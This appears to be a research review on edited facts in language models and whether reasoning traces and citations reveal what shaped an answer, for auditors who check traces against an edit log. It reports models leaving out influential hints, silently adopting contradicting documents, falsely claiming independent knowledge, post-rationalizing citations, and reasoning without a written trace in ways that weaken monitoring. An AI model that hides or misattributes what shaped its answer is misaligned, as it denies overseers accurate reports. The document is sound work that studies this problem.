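For the Mathews edit, h is the edited model's activation at the end of "the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews", and e is the original model's activation on "This is about the United Kingdom". Both come from the layer where the second hop finishes reading. L_keep keeps the activation for the same phrase from changing when it names any of three other people, so that the edit doesn't also change Aaron's citizenship, for example. The training data contains no multi-hop questions.

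Shi tested the method on 213 questions from MQuAKE in which an edit supplies the bridge entity and the model has to recall the second fact itself. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
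| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

LEGIBLE made edited facts easier to combine than facts the model had learned in its original training. Even if the edited questions had easier second hops, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LEGIBLE also improved accuracy on the original questions. When Shi used it to write true facts back into Qwen2.5, which added no new information, accuracy on those questions rose from 54% to 67%. Fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 46%.

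The scores in the table somewhat overstate how well models reason silently, because a model could write up to ten tokens, enough to name a country before giving its capital. Under a stricter rule that rejected any output naming the bridge entity or the old answer, Qwen2.5 scored 15% after fine-tuning, 35% on its original facts and 50% after LEGIBLE. LEGIBLE still scored highest, but these stricter scores better measure how often a model can answer without the written step.

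LEGIBLE also damages related facts. After LEGIBLE edits, Qwen2.5 still correctly answered 66% of questions about the same relation for other subjects, compared with 42% after fine-tuning and 98% after AlphaEdit. This damage can make it impossible to match a trace to the edit log. For example, if the Mathews edit also made the model treat Aaron as British, a trace could accurately report the citizenship the model used for Aaron, but the log would have no entry for it.

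### How edits spread: CaKE, ROME and ACE

Yao and colleagues, who developed CaKE, argue instead that an edit fails to spread because the model's circuits for multi-hop reasoning don't use it. CaKE trains the model on practice questions, written by another language model, that require the new fact. With Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on Shi's full set of two-hop questions from 71% to 75%, but the table shows no consistent gain over fine-tuning when the edit supplied the bridge. According to Shi, CaKE's improvement came entirely from questions whose answers were already in its training text.

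In 241 of the 300 two-hop cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, the answer was itself the new object of an edit. After plain fine-tuning, the three models answered 81–89% of these questions, again without a trace. Suppose the log contains the edit that makes London the capital of the United States, and a user asks for the capital of Aaron's country. The model has just been trained to say "London" and may well do so at once. It would then not need a trace, whether it had combined two facts or merely repeated a learned phrase.

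The depth of a targeted weight edit also matters. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers and prompted it to answer directly. The table shows how often the model recalled the edited fact and how often it answered the two-hop question.

| Edited layer | First hop edited: recall | First hop edited: two-hop | Second hop edited: recall | Second hop edited: two-hop |
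|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

The paper attributes the decline for first-hop edits to "hopping too late", meaning that the model finds the new bridge only after the layers that hold the next fact. But the model also became much worse at recalling the edit when the question used different wording, which would lower two-hop accuracy regardless of order. The results for second-hop edits are clearer evidence that order matters, because two-hop accuracy rose even though recall fell.

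Putting copies of the same edit in six layers raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of that gain came from second-hop edits, where accuracy reached 39.8%. Accuracy on first-hop edits fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The copies also made the model much more likely to apply an edit to the wrong subject (its specificity score fell from 76.3 to 17.0) and made its text repetitive. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model repeating the edited object whenever a question looks similar.

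ROME and AlphaEdit have a further difficulty with second-hop edits. Both attach the new fact to the subject's name, but a two-hop question doesn't name the subject of the second fact, which is the bridge entity. AlphaEdit answered only 2–12% of such questions correctly in Shi's tests. A trace that named the bridge would supply the missing subject, so in principle the written step should be close to essential for these edits. But Gao and colleagues found that models edited this way also do badly with a trace, so the argument from necessity applies to few correct answers.

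Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, studied individual neurons instead of whole layers. They distinguish "value" neurons, which contribute directly to the answer, from "query" neurons, which activate the value neurons. In GPT-J, query neurons tended to become active one or two layers before value neurons. Masking the 100 most important query neurons in layer 16 reduced the model's two-hop ability by 46.2%, and masking those in layer 18 reduced it by 61.9%. In the next three layers examined, the number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6, from 16 to 4 and from 33 to 7. The paper concludes that the bridge entity acts as a query that retrieves the next fact.

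The masking test shows that these neurons matter, but it is less specific than Shi's patching because removing important neurons can damage many functions at once. Shi's patching replaces one entity with another, which changes what the model is reasoning about. Yang and colleagues' editing method updates both kinds of neuron and averaged 58.2% multi-hop accuracy on Qwen3-8B, against 28.8% for ROME. But their prompts used worked examples and chain-of-thought reasoning, so these scores don't measure how often the model could use an edit without written reasoning.

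### Better edits weaken the guarantee

A model that has absorbed an edit more fully has less need to write it down. Suppose, for illustration, that Qwen2.5 answered 90% of Shi's 213 questions correctly with a trace. After fine-tuning, at least 67% of those correct answers would have needed some writing. After LEGIBLE, that minimum would be only 21%. Under the strict scores, the minimums would be 83% and 44%, a smaller but still substantial drop.

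Like LEGIBLE, Gao and colleagues' method of training on background stories has this effect. Their Qwen3-32B model answered 89.0% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions directly. Shi's version of the method scored much lower, at 34% on Qwen2.5-7B, but that model is smaller and the test included only questions in which the edit supplied the bridge.

These improvements help anyone who wants an edit to work. An operator who corrects a drug's classification wants every later answer about that drug to change, including the short ones. But the same improvements let the correction influence an answer whose trace never mentions it. Using a weaker editing method to keep the trace informative would be a poor choice, because the edited model would get more direct answers wrong.

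A model that can answer silently may still rely on its written step when it has one. Shi's experiments don't test this, because they measure what the models can do without a trace. High silent accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a trace is unfaithful, but it does mean that the operator needs other evidence of whether the model relied on the trace, such as the effect of changing it.

### Silent reasoning in current models

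Shi's models have 4 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models have become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps, at least when the facts come from their original training. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The two facts rarely appear together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. Always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%.

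| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini result is somewhat uncertain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off that model's reasoning and had to discourage it through the prompt. Any response that returned reasoning was marked wrong, but there is a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without returning it.

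Filler also raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The numbers are unrelated to Tesla or the elements, so this is direct evidence that extra tokens can help a model combine facts even if they don't state the bridge. A long trace could help in the same way, so even a useful trace wouldn't prove that the model had used the particular facts in it.

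Greenblatt also put the facts for each hop in the prompt as lookup tables. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly without a reasoning trace. Looking up facts in a table is simpler than recalling them, but it closely resembles using an edit log placed in a prompt. So a capable model may not need to write the bridge when the edits are in the prompt.

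By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts, ran each at least 20 times on Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked that the reported number of reasoning tokens was zero for both models. To answer one group of questions, a model has to start from a city, identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then lengthened the chain by describing the city indirectly.

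| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and these 24 prompts are among those Subramani found most instructive, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all of them. The Mathews question has two hops and no obscure facts.

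A broader test also suggests that newer models can do more without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5's was about 3 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That range is uncertain because Astra had almost perfect scores on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the estimate depends on adding hypothetical longer tasks that it would fail. On the test suite's lookup task, which has chains of up to ten hops, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 63% and Astra's was 100%.

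Astra's design may be part of the reason. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Looping could help with the ordering problem that limits ROME, because a bridge found late in one pass would be available to the early layers in the next. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies looping as a way to help models combine stored facts without written reasoning.

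Reading traces relies partly on the assumption that written text is the only way for the results of later layers to return to earlier ones. This is true of ordinary transformers, but *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that it may not be true of looped models, depending on how they share stored activations between passes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who said a few hours after the first reports about Astra's design that its hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. Subramani does not find this reassuring, because Astra's performance suggests that even a modest increase in depth can allow many more unwritten reasoning steps if the model can retrieve facts repeatedly.

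None of these tests of large models used edited facts. Their results apply most directly to in-context edits, which need no recall from the weights, and to edits that a model has learned as well as its original knowledge. Astra might still struggle to use a fact learned through ordinary fine-tuning without writing it out. Looping could return the new bridge entity to the early layers, but those layers might still be unable to use it if fine-tuning had stored it only as a word to output.

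## Do models say what changed their answer? Planted hints and contradicting documents

A capable model can often combine facts without writing them down, so an operator needs separate evidence that its traces include the information it used. Because nobody knows in advance what information a model will use, researchers add a hint to the prompt, check that it changed the answer, and then look for the hint in the trace.

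The first audit condition is that the trace mentions a fact if the model used it. The published tests of this condition use suggested answers and misleading documents instead of edits, so their relevance depends on how closely those resemble an edited fact in a prompt.

### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. The model then received the same question with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Young counted the hint as influential if the model dropped its first answer and chose the hinted one. A grader then read the traces from those cases alone and decided whether they acknowledged the hint:

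acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer with an acknowledgement ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Young calls this the faithfulness rate. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, it keeps its answer on 62, moves to the hinted option on 30 and moves to one of the other two options on 8. Only the 30 questions where it moved to the hinted option count, so if 21 of those traces acknowledge the hint, the rate is 21/30, or 70%.

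The eight stray changes, though, suggest that the model sometimes changes its answer for no particular reason. They fall on two unhinted options, so chance might also explain about four of the 30 switches to the hinted one. The hint would not have caused those four switches, so there would be no influence to mention in their traces. If none of the four mentions the hint, the rate among the other 26 is 21/26, or 81%. Young reduced this noise by setting the models to always choose the most likely next token, but hosted models can still vary between runs.

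The test doesn't measure the second audit condition, because Young didn't grade traces in which the hint didn't change the answer. A model that mentioned every hint, including those that didn't change its answer, would score 100%.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Young traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They biased models on hard reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by making the answers to the worked examples follow a pattern. The bias changed the models' answers, but the traces contained other reasons for them.

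Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training on correct answers raised the rates a little before they levelled off.

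Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models of 7 to 685 billion parameters and 498 questions. Claude Sonnet 4, the main grader, found acknowledgements in 69.7% of the influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model had a higher rate than the older one.

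DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the grading criteria were broader, and the hosted model may have changed. A 36-point difference for nominally the same model suggests that none of these percentages is a stable property of a model, since they depend on the hint and the grader.

### Two graders and two meanings of "acknowledge"

Young also graded every case with a second system. It first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and accepted any trace that contained them. Three language models then voted on the rest. The overall rate under this system was 82.6%, almost 13 points above Sonnet's figure for the same 10,276 cases.

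| Hint | Cases | Sonnet | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

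The professor hint accounts for about two thirds of the net difference. Sonnet had to decide whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning the trace depended on it to reach the answer. The word search accepts a trace that names the professor but gives independent reasons for the same option, while Sonnet may reject it. On the professor cases, agreement between the two graders was barely above chance (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

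Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports a third figure, 74.4%, from the word search alone, with no models voting. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, although Young writes that the ranking of the models is stable across graders. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so there is no independent check on which grader makes fewer mistakes.

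The two main figures are useful to an auditor for different purposes. A trace that names the professor helps an auditor find the text that changed an answer, even if the model denies relying on him. The pipeline's figure is closer to measuring that kind of mention. Sonnet's stricter question is the right one for learning whether the model reports its reliance. In at least 43% of the professor cases, the pipeline accepted a trace that Sonnet rejected, although the model had switched to the professor's answer.

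### Thinking text and answer text

Young also searched the models' thinking text and answer text separately for words from the hint. On average, about 87.5% of thinking texts contained them, compared with about 28.6% of answer texts. The table shows how much these percentages varied.

| Model | Thinking text | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
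| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their replies. The data don't go that far. The prompt told the models to select one answer, and a reply that gives little more than a letter has no room to mention the professor in the hint. The thinking text typically ran to between 800 and 3,800 tokens, so a keyword had far more chances to appear there, including in sentences that dismissed the hint. The figures do show that an auditor who stores only the replies will miss most mentions of the hint.

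*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave models more room to explain their answers. It paired exam questions in psychology, economics and health that five recent models could reliably answer with a generated document arguing for a wrong option. The models had to write a justification of two to four sentences before giving the letter of their answer. A judge then checked both texts for any statement that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

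Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, flagged it much more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. So models sometimes leave a conflict out of a reply even when there is space to mention it. Claude, however, flagged the conflict more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

Claude's result may be due to what Anthropic lets users see. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the model's raw chain of thought, and users can read only a summary written by a different model. Unless Luo and colleagues had special access, they graded Claude on these summaries, which could have omitted a flag that the original reasoning contained.

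### Who can read the raw text

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was used in the 2025 hint study, returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. So an outside researcher could not repeat that study in the same form on a current Claude model.

OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens either, and developers have to request a summary. Google describes the text it offers for Gemini as summaries of the model's raw thoughts. DeepSeek and Qwen return the chain of thought verbatim, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke. He lists Claude too, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts this for its current models. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS, also writes its reasoning as ordinary text that anyone running it can read, as the programmer Armin Ronacher points out.

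| Models | What a developer can read in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | A summary; recent models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it |
| GPT-6 family | A summary, if the developer asks for it |
| Gemini | A summary, if the developer asks for it |
| DeepSeek, Qwen | The raw thinking text |
| GPT-OSS | The raw thinking text |

The companies restrict access partly to protect their models. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI limits how developers can reuse stored reasoning between requests, in part to guard against distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

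Whether an operator can read an edited model's raw reasoning trace depends largely on the type of edit. Editing weights requires having them, so an operator who does this can usually read the trace. In-context edits work with any model, including those that return only summaries of their reasoning. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, but one edited fact among several in a chain may not count as a key idea. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is unreliable, because several recent Claude models may refuse.

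### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to calling a trace unfaithful whenever it omits the hint. It argues that a trace compresses computation spread over many parts of the network into a few sentences, so some factors will always be left out. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

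The paper first reproduced the standard result. When three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered everyday reasoning questions, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. The paper then examined whether those traces affected the answer in other ways.

One test replaced the whole trace with three dots and left the hint in the prompt. If the answer changed, the trace had been contributing to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of traces in many settings, and for 60% in one. In a second test, which made the model unlearn individual steps, at least half of the eligible traces from the smallest Llama model counted as faithful.

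The paper also used causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer after reading question x and trace c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the trace that the model wrote after seeing it. Then:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

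The first line adds the hint but keeps the old trace. The second removes the hint but supplies the trace generated with it. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% at first, 25% when only the hint is added, and 40% when only the new trace is supplied. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for every small model and every set of questions, even though none of these traces mentioned the professor. The direct route was generally stronger when tags in the prompt gave away the answer, while the indirect route was generally stronger when black squares marked the suggested option. Results for two larger models were more mixed, and for Qwen-3-32B, the traces written after the tag hint made the hinted answer less likely.

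These results refute the claim that the traces have no effect on the answer, but they don't show that the traces give the model's real reasons. Suppose the professor's opinion settles the answer and the model then writes an argument to fit it. If a model is given this argument without the hint, the argument may well lead it to the same answer. The trace would then have an indirect effect on the answer even though it was a rationalisation.

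### More samples, more mentions

To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, the paper also sampled 128 responses to each question. It kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer, counted the c that mentioned the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With the other two hints, more samples hardly helped the small models. The paper interprets the rise with the professor hint as a sign that the models could mention the professor but often left him out for brevity.

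Random mentions could also explain this curve. If a model mentions the hint at random in 13% of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The paper argues that random mentions would give similar growth for every type of hint, with only the starting rates differing. But growth from a low enough starting rate looks flat. At 0.5% per trace, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 8%. Also, an operator normally stores only the trace that came with the answer, so a mention in another sample doesn't help.

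The paper's grader is another weakness. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from the same 100 labelled cases, about 16 traces mentioned the hint, and the grader found five of them and wrongly flagged nine others. A grader that always answered "no mention" would then have agreed with the human labels 84 times. The paper repeated two of its tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and its conclusions held.

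Researchers also need to test whether a trace is reliable when it does acknowledge a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared acknowledgement of an authority's opinion with the opinion's causal effect, measured by swapping internal activations. Across 30 traces the correlation was 0.006, which the paper calls inconclusive because the sample was small and selected for strong effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) cautions that pushing a model to acknowledge cues more often does not necessarily make it more faithful, since it may just be talking about the cue more.

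The reply is right about the word "faithful". A trace can report some of the computation accurately and still omit a hint, so a low acknowledgement rate does not prove that the whole trace is false. But this should reassure an auditor much less, because the first audit condition requires the trace to mention the decisive fact. A trace that omits it fails, whether the cause is brevity or something worse. A trace that is influenced by a hint but doesn't mention it may even be harder to audit than one that has no effect on the answer. Suppose the prompt suggests "London", and the model argues that Mathews must have held a British passport because his family was English. The argument may have affected the answer, but an auditor who followed it would search the log for an edit that nobody made.

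### Documents that contradict the model's memory

A hint usually proposes an answer with little or no support. A document that contradicts a fact the model learned in training is closer to an in-context edit, and how it is written strongly affects whether models follow it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites one experiment in which researchers only swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In another, the passages were fluent and written to support the false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time.

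*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a later paper by the same author, examines the reasoning behind these choices. It uses 200 factual questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking switched on as two of its eight models. In one condition, the model saw its own earlier answer, then a user's claim to have found a source that disagreed. In another, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

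In 71 pairs of responses to the obscure questions, the same model followed the document under one instruction and rejected it under the other. The reasoning in these pairs was very similar, with an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one example, Claude was asked about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. In both responses, Claude recalled that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It followed the document in one response, after allowing that there might be another Seki who was a politician, and rejected the document in the other.

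Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a trace displays knowledge that stays the same whichever way the model decides. That is plausible, but the similarity score is a poor guide to whether the trace explains the decision. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which indicate the source the model claims to have followed. The score also mainly reflects the topic. Two traces about Mathews that differed only in naming the United Kingdom and London instead of the United States and Washington would be very similar as texts, even though those few words would be all an auditor needed.

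The sample for each model is also small. No model contributed more than 13 pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 contributed three. GPT-4o, with 12, was the only one whose reasoning changed reliably with its answer. The study also reports that thinking text differed more between opposite answers than the replies did. But 20 of the 23 pairs in that comparison come from Gemini and Claude, whose developers return summaries of the thinking text, so it mostly compares summaries with replies.

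### False claims of independent knowledge

Some models followed the document and wrote that they already knew the fact. When Llama 4 Maverick was asked about The Hague and given a document that placed it in Douglas County, it wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists. An auditor who believed this trace would look for a fault in the model's training instead of in the prompt.

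Jeripity Venkata searched the responses that gave the document's false answer for ones that used a phrase such as "I know" near that answer without crediting the document. The search flagged 3.6% of these responses from DeepSeek-R1, 15.2% from Llama, and between 4.2% and 6.2% from each of the other six models. A manual check found that about 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms, which would lower Llama's rate to about 9%.

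The true rate in ordinary use could still be higher. The totals suggest that about two thirds of these responses came from a third condition, in which the model was told to answer only from the document and so had little reason to claim independent knowledge. The search also left out responses that adopted the false fact without naming any source, a failure that is harder to notice and probably more common.

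Luo and colleagues call that "silent adoption" and found it was the main way their models went wrong. In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were more likely to keep the original answer. Responses that followed the document must therefore have flagged the conflict less often than the overall rate of one third, and their traces are the ones that matter most to an auditor. Gemini and the Qwen model also, in a fair number of cases, flagged the conflict and followed the document anyway.

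In a second experiment with realistic writing tasks, the models flagged more plausible documents less often, from nearly 100% of the time for the least plausible to about 25% for the most plausible. A model might therefore object to a faulty edit that makes Mathews a citizen of the Moon but not comment on one that makes a drug dosage slightly wrong.

Neither study traces the cause of an individual answer. Jeripity Venkata's study is explicitly correlational. It compares what models wrote with what they chose, but does not alter the reasoning to see whether the choice changes. It found that models gave lower confidence ratings when they were about to follow the document, but on obscure questions confidence was only weakly related to actual knowledge, explaining about 2% of the variation.

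### How well a hint stands in for an edit

An in-context edit differs from both kinds of planted text in its status and its place in the reasoning.

| | Hint | Contradicting document | In-context edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | The final answer | Usually the final answer | Often a premise |
| What the prompt asks | Usually nothing | To weigh it, use it or distrust it | To treat it as true |
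| What a mention requires | Referring to the hint | Naming the document or the conflict | Stating the edited fact |

An edit should be easier to find in a trace than a hint because the edited fact is a premise of the argument. Given the hint "a professor thinks the answer is London", a model can argue for London without referring to the professor. Given the edit to Mathews's citizenship, the natural argument for London includes the United Kingdom as a step, and writing that step already counts as a mention. There is also no reason for the model to leave out a fact that the operator told it to use. High acknowledgement rates are therefore more likely for edits than for hints, and the 25% from 2025 is probably too low as a forecast for edits.

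Young cites contrary evidence from a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. An edit is meant to be helpful, so a model may treat it as background that needs no comment. That would matter little if the trace still stated the fact, but the auditor could not tell the edit from ordinary knowledge.

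Where the text appears also matters. Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but an operator with a long edit log may use a retrieval program to supply the edits. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's views, such as a political leaning. They placed identical text in either the user's message or a tool call's result, and counted how often a trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to that information.

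Every model did so less often when the text came from the tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the related gap in unreported influence for only seven of them. Direct statements fared better than raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer the user's views. This is encouraging for edits, which are normally direct statements.

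Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as a monitor to detect the tailoring, with and without the trace. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trace improved detection by at most 0.02 for text in the user's message and made no measurable difference for text from a tool. The monitor could find nearly everything from the final answer alone. A political slant is visible in an answer in a way that an edited citizenship is not, so a trace may help an auditor more than it helped this monitor.

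A closer test would replace the hint with an edit. The researcher would keep the cases where adding the Mathews edit changes the answer from Washington to London, and count the traces that state that Mathews is a British citizen. TRACK's paired answers would also allow the researcher to grade the traces from the remaining cases, which hint tests leave out.

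## Asking the model to cite its source

A trace can state that Mathews was a British citizen without indicating that this fact is an edit. An operator could number the edits in the prompt and tell the model to end each sentence with the number of the edit it relied on, or with "none". The training examples for Reason-KE++ contained similar citations, but the later reward did not encourage them.

Suppose the prompt contains three edits:

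| Number | Edit |
|---|---|
| 412 | Eddie Mathews, citizenship: United States → United Kingdom |
| 655 | Hank Aaron, birthplace: Mobile → Chicago |
| 977 | United States, capital: Washington, D.C. → London |

Asked for the capital of Mathews's country, the model might write: "Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom [412]. The capital of the United Kingdom is London [none]." A program could check this output against the edit log in three steps:

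1. It looks up each cited number and rejects any that was not in the prompt.
2. It checks that the sentence contains the subject and the new object of the cited entry. The first sentence passes because it contains "Mathews" and "United Kingdom".
3. For each sentence marked "none", it searches the log for an entry that states the same fact. It finds no entry for the British capital, so the second sentence passes too.

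This works only if the model follows the citation format. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, required every sentence to end with exactly one citation, though the citations were to numbered passages instead of edits. Qwen2.5-7B broke this rule in 9% to 30% of its answers, depending on the dataset.

When the model cites its source, the auditor can use each citation to match a sentence to a log entry without interpreting the sentence's wording. But the program has checked only that the sentence agrees with the entry, and the model may have got the fact from somewhere else.

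### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in systems that answer from retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. A model that already knows the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory, then look for a document that supports the answer and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The output is identical to that of a model that read the answer in the document.

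With a false edit such as the Mathews one, the two properties are hard to separate, because the model almost certainly got "United Kingdom" from entry 412. But if the log records a true update, such as a new prime minister whom the model already knows from training, a citation of that entry will be correct whether or not the model used it. This matters if the entry turns out to be wrong and the model has the same mistake in its weights, because deleting the entry will not change the answer.

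### Planting words to attract a citation

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered real users' questions from five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short statement the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked again. The model should not cite that document just because it now contains a few words without context.

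The model cited the altered document for 12% of statements when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures cover only the reruns in which the model repeated the statement, about two thirds of the total.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and got much lower rates. When they planted four words in a relevant but uncited passage, the model switched its citation to that passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. The rates may be lower because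 the format allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

They also showed how such a test can mislead without a control. They planted words in passages chosen because the model had already cited them for another sentence, so the citation rate before planting was 100%. After planting, the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like a strong effect without the earlier figure. Wallat and colleagues report no such control, so their 55% is informative only if they counted citations for the planted statement alone, as their description suggests.

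Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not where the original answer came from, so I would not read the 57% as the share of unfaithful citations. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that a planted passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

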